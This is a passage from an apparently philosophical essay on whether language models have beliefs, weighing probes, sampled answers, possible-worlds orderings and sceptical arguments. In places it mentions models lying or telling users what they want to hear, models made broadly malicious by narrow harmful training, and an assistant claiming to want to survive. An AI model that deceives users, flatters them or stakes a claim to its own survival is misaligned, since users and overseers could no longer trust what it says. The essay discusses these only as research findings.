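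Behavioural evidence also needs to be supplemented with internal evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their role-playing models, whose activations had barely changed, often withdrew a historical figure's false claims when challenged, while staying in character. The probe's score weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one above. Both kinds of evidence are therefore useful, which supports Friedman and Duede's view that probes need behavioural evidence, but not the stronger view that behavioural evidence should always come first.

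### A plausibility ordering inside a network

Doxastic logic needs a ranking of worlds, but a truth probe scores one statement at a time. In the French example, the ordering was w1 < w2 < w4 < w3, with the actual arrangement first and the Dutch one second. Applying a probe to a full description of each world, such as "Paris is the capital of France and its parliament sits elsewhere", may not recover this ordering. The descriptions of w2, w3 and w4 are all false, and a probe trained only to separate true statements from false ones is not trained to rank the false ones by plausibility.

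A network might instead store a probability for every alternative. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this with sequences from artificial processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after each symbol. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations of ordinary language models. The paper also checked whether the models were tracking only the next symbol, since two hidden states can predict the same next symbol and still lead to different sequences later.

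Such a list of probabilities would rank the alternatives, and conditioning it on new information would predict the next ranking. However, the models learned these processes from thousands of symbols in their prompts. The result shows that a network can represent uncertainty over a few alternatives, but not that it stores a similar list for the possible locations of the French government.

The ordering might also exist only in how activations change under a supposition. Researchers could tell a model to suppose that parliament sits outside Paris, then use a probe to check whether it still treats Paris as the capital, as it should under the ordering above. They could also shift the activations for "parliament sits in Paris" towards falsehood without changing the prompt. If the model then behaved as though w2 were actual, rather than w4, the shift would have the same effect as revision by spheres.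 This proposal combines two existing techniques, but it depends on a truth direction that stays reliable under suppositions, and even a simple instruction can change that direction.

### When the probe and the answers disagree

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Lyon" 97 times out of 100, but a probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 0.9. Neither result should automatically take precedence. The model may be lying, playing a role or complying with the user, or the probe may have failed on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Researchers should first test the probe on statements with known answers in the same kind of conversation.

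They can then look at behaviour that depends on the belief without asking the model to state it. If the model still sends a traveller with business at a French ministry to Paris, and shifting its activations along the probe's direction changes the destination, the probe's reading deserves more weight than the 97 answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* provides some support for this, since its probes predicted well which answers a model would retract.

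If the model instead books a hotel in Lyon, defends its answer when challenged and draws new conclusions from it, its answers deserve more weight. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar cases in models that became broadly malicious through narrow, harmful training. For some kinds of statement, the models' behaviour changed a lot while the probe's scores hardly changed.

If a model plans for Paris in one task and Lyon in another, researchers should separate its probe readings by context, as they would separate its sampled answers.

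## Arguments that language models have no beliefs

Researchers who use sampling, betting or probing to find a language model's beliefs assume that it may have some. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey opinion on this in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. At one extreme, critics say that talk of a model's beliefs mistakenly treats machines as people. A milder view is that such talk is a useful pretence. Goldstein and Levinstein take the middle position that models represent the world but may behave too erratically to have beliefs. At the other extreme, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so chatbots have both.

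### Why a good fit settles so little

Even if a set of possible worlds fitted a model's answers perfectly, this would not refute the claim that the model has no beliefs, because the same structure fits much simpler things. A thermostat, for example, fits the logic better than any language model does. It can be described with two worlds, one where the room is cold and one where it is warm. When the sensor reads 15 degrees, the cold world is the only compatible one, and each world has an arrow to it. This satisfies all four KD45 axioms. When the reading rises to 22 degrees, the warm world becomes the only compatible one, as revision by spheres requires.

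An encyclopedia also fits the possible-worlds account of belief if its articles never contradict one another. The worlds compatible with it are those where everything in it is true, so it "believes" its contents and everything that follows from them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and looks each one up. If its makers chose the replies carefully, it would pass every test of coherence and belief revision.

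Language models are not lookup machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner point out that these models produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It first memorised the training examples, so it answered those perfectly but failed on new ones. It then learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers.

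Fitting an ordering of worlds to a language model is also more informative than fitting one to an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia doesn't answer questions under suppositions, so any ordering of the remaining worlds fits it equally well. A language model's answers can conflict with an ordering, so we learn something about the model when an ordering predicts answers we haven't yet seen. But a sceptic can accept the ordering as a good summary of the model's output and still deny that it describes beliefs.

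A bad fit between a language model's behaviour and the axioms of doxastic logic doesn't prove that the model has no beliefs, because people break the axioms too. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people accepted invalid arguments more readily when the conclusions were believable, and others in which language models made the same kind of mistake. Since such errors don't rule out belief in people, the serious arguments against belief in language models appeal to something the logic leaves out.

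### Contact with the world

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged people to keep reminding themselves how these systems actually work. The version published in 2024, *Talking about Large Language Models*, contains this argument:

1. To have beliefs in the full sense, a system must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which includes changing its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world we share.
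2. A bare language model, meaning the trained network alone, only predicts which words are likely to follow others. It has nothing outside the text to check its words against.
3. So a bare language model has no beliefs.

The network completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and it uses "the Shire" to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. People know that one answer concerns the real world and the other a novel, but the network does the same thing in both cases. If we built a set of worlds directly from its answers, Frodo would exist in all of them. The model would probably output "yes" if asked whether Frodo is a fictional character, but on Shanahan's view that reply is also just a likely sequence of words.

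Shanahan makes an exception for larger systems that contain a language model. The word "belief" is a little less misleading for a system that consults websites and corrects itself, because it has some access to an external reality. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that the argument concerns when the word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. It becomes more appropriate step by step, from the bare network to a chatbot, then to systems that can see, run code or control a robot. A simple chatbot can't check whether a particular pot is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where such checks are possible.

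Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related challenge, that a system trained only on text cannot represent the world. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so a causal chain leads from cats to the model's activations. Representation doesn't always require such a chain. Falling air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, so the barometer represents the approaching storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A capable enough system could also work out what kind of world would produce the text it reads, much as scientists infer things too small to see.

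Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on a patchwork of rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. Still, it tracked the state of the board, which its training data never showed directly. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model can do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them.

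These replies show that a network can represent things beyond its text, but not that it can check whether its representations are correct, which is what Shanahan requires. Tools help more with this checking. The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe write a program, test it and change their plan when the tests fail. The tests give them evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the program. Shanahan's argument still applies to a network without tools, but it is much weaker against these agents.

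This means that when we construct beliefs from sampled answers, the believer may be the whole system, including tools such as web search. A hundred answers sampled with web search off could reflect the beliefs of a different believer than a hundred sampled with it on.

A related argument starts from Grace Helton's view that you believe something only if you can change your mind when strong evidence counts against it. A model's weights stay fixed while people talk to it, so it might seem to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from examples and corrections within a conversation. They allow that the weights might hold only fixed dispositions, which are not beliefs, while the activations hold beliefs that change. In that case, the spheres that belief revision changes would belong to a conversation, not to the weights.

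### Truth as the aim of belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model may represent the world and still argue that a purely pre-trained one has no beliefs:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false.
2. Pre-training gives a model's internal states a different standard, which is how well they help to predict the training text.
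3. So none of a purely pre-trained model's internal states are beliefs.

They contrast belief with imagination. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is not a mistake, but believing it is, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen. Learning true things from a model doesn't show that the model believes them, since we can also learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed by.

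A detailed internal picture of the world wouldn't change the conclusion. Pre-training selects for predicting text, so it would favor a simplified, false picture over a true one if the false picture predicted the text better.

A set of possible worlds doesn't show whether someone believes something or only imagines it. Hintikka's clause works for any attitude with a content, so if you imagine running a restaurant, we can describe what you imagine by the worlds where you run one. The same set of worlds could therefore represent a belief in one system and something else in another.

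Hofweber and colleagues allow three ways for a model to acquire the aim of truth: developers can fine-tune it for truthfulness, connect it to the world through something like a camera, or train it on text they selected for being true. The third way has a strange consequence if two teams train identical networks on identical texts and end up with the same weights, but only one team chose the texts because they were true. Only that team's network would be a candidate for having beliefs, even though no test of answers, choices or activations could tell the two networks apart.

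A good reply draws on the "stochastic parrots" debate over whether models merely reproduce statistical patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can help a model predict text, because a model that has learned some physics will predict a physics textbook better. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that truth is then only a means to prediction, not the aim. But natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and truth was presumably only a means to those. If human belief can still aim at truth, it is hard to see why a model's state that helps prediction by being true could never do so.

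The disagreement matters less for the models most people use, since developers normally fine-tune them. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences can select internal states for factual accuracy, even in a model with no camera or body. On either view, whether a model has beliefs can depend on its training history as well as its answers.

### Whether the answers mean anything

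The step from answers to propositions assumes that the answer "Paris" means that Paris is the capital of France. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this assumption in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what the words mean, and that language models lack such intentions and beliefs. They conclude that whatever models write is meaningless.

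To support the requirement of intentions, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her listeners could easily take her words as a true statement about the equipment. So her intention helps determine what she said. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word "bat".

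Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even such implicit intentions. A program splits text into tokens chosen for efficient processing, which often don't match units of meaning, and converts each token to a number. The word "bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or to equipment. The same kind of network could process amino acid sequences instead, and would have no way to detect the difference.

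We nevertheless find the output meaningful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. They call this *ersatz* meaning and compare it to reading a sentence in a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the construction goes wrong before any question of belief arises. They also treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, so they could accept all the mathematics. But on their view, 97 answers of "Paris" would be 97 similar strings, and the researcher who grouped them would be supplying the proposition.

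The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The word starts with the same list of numbers every time, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network changes that list using the surrounding words, so the word's later activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question. This is more than a record of which tokens follow which, whether or not it amounts to understanding.

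Others deny that reference requires the intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Lucy, who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website and knows nothing true about the mathematician. She can still refer to Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, since someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use.

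Of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, the most challenging for a possible-worlds account is an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If a community produced texts in English* with the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on our texts. Suppose that "the capital" and "the seat of parliament" swapped meanings in English*. In the French example, w2 and w3 would then trade places, changing the ordering from w1 < w2 < w4 < w3 to w1 < w3 < w4 < w2. Both orderings would fit the model's answers equally well, so the answers alone can't determine which worlds they are about.

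The history of the texts might determine it. Writers of English* would say that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam and that parliament sits in The Hague, which would be false in their language. For their texts to have the same statistics as ours, these writers would have to be wrong about a great deal or live in a different world. A model's actions could also help determine it. Millière and Buckner note that correspondences between two structures are easy to find, and that a correspondence can give a system's states their content only if the system's success depends on that correspondence. For example, a model that books hotels succeeds only if its traveller ends up in the right city.

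Even if the outputs were meaningless, it would not follow that models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person could pronounce French sentences without understanding them and still have plenty of beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that models lack beliefs about words, so using their conclusion to show that models lack beliefs in general would be partly circular.

### Role play

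A different argument accepts that chatbot conversations express beliefs but attributes them to characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reason as follows:

1. A chatbot continues the conversation in a way that suits the character described so far.
2. The underlying network could play countless other characters, and none of them is its true voice.
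3. So the chatbot does not literally believe what its character says. It is "role-play all the way down".

A chatbot that agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer narrows the set of objects it could still name. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it sometimes names a different object.

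The chatbot resembles a believer who rules out possible worlds one by one, but it isn't discovering anything, because it never chose an object. A shrinking set of worlds can represent what a conversation has left open without representing anyone's beliefs. The example depends on the chatbot having no private notes. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write down an object at the start and keep to it.

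"Role Play with Large Language Models" also uses repeated sampling to distinguish kinds of false answer. A chatbot that is making things up will give many different answers. One whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep saying that France are the champions, much like a person who sincerely believes it. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also give stable answers in one conversation, but it will tell different lies to different buyers. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs would expect the same results, so the test can't settle whether they do.

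The comparison with human players raises a problem for this view. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Roberta plays a character called the Ruthless Queen. Roberta's wish to continue the game and her beliefs about how the Queen behaves explain what the Queen does, so we don't need to attribute a mind to the Queen. But this explanation works only because Roberta has beliefs. If a language model plays characters in the same way, it should have beliefs about them too. Shanahan and colleagues deny that it has any, so their comparison with an actor is less close than it first seems.

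Sturgeon and colleagues provide evidence that something in the model stays the same when the character changes. With a suitable prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as a historical figure every time they asked, but its internal representation of truth changed little. They also fine-tuned the model on a figure's replies and used a probe to score claims on a scale from 0 (typical falsehoods) to 1 (typical truths). False claims that the figure would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted in the figure's time and are still true. The fine-tuned model used the figure's false claims in later reasoning only about 35% of the time. These results support calling such characters roles, but they count against the idea that nothing lies beneath the roles.

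The role-play description is less convincing for some models in the same experiments. Models that had become broadly malicious after narrow harmful training used their false claims in later reasoning 82% of the time. Shanahan and colleagues focus on models that have not been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They still find role play a useful description of fine-tuned models, but warn that such training may blur the distinction between the network and its characters. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) goes further and finds "little to distinguish role play from authenticity" when a fine-tuned assistant answers factual questions. The same does not hold for the assistant's claims to want to survive, since it may have no self to preserve.

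If a language model is role-playing, each character needs its own set of possible worlds. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that a model maintains a distribution over possible characters at every point in a conversation. When 70% of the model's answers name town A, every character might be 70% confident that A is correct, or 70% of the characters might be certain of it. Sampling replies to a single prompt can't distinguish these possibilities.

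### Stable goals

The interpretationist view that beliefs and desires come together gives one more argument:

1. Nothing has beliefs unless it also has desires, and desires require reasonably stable goals.
2. A language model's behaviour changes with small changes in the prompt, so it has no stable goals.
3. So a language model has no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They are less worried that models mostly produce text, because some models control robot arms, and a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

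They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might contain a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. If the agents are separate, each needs its own set of worlds, but its sampled answers can still be sincere. A model that only wants to please will say what it expects the user to like, so its sampled answers may be a poor guide to what it believes.

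Coding agents make it harder to defend the claim that models lack goals. They break a large task into parts, write an explicit plan, and keep working towards the result through many failures. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to follow the plan.

They also give reasons to doubt that models have the right dispositions to act. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions instead of a unified set of aims. They conclude that the question remains open.

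These doubts are not equally strong. Starting from a blank slate is a design choice, and Millière and Buckner mention agents with added memory. A goal that comes from someone else can still guide action, as an employer's instructions guide an employee, though the employee also has personal reasons for following them. The patchwork is more troubling because an agent's behaviour in one task might be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

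Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's distinction between agency and desire. An agent learns to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably do this. Desires also require a coherent set of goals that the system has learned and uses in practical reasoning, which most of these systems lack. The argument from unstable goals therefore fails against many current agents if belief requires only agency, but it still has force if belief requires desires of Butlin's kind.

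Representationalists have less reason to worry about goals, although they too usually expect beliefs to guide behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to answer on their view because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

Doxastic logic has no symbol for desire, so a lack of goals wouldn't affect how well a set of possible worlds fits a model's answers. A lack of goals would matter more when researchers infer beliefs from choices, but long tasks make that inference easier. If a coding agent follows clear instructions for hours, researchers can take the goal as given and use the agent's hundreds of edits and tests to work out what it takes to be true of the program.
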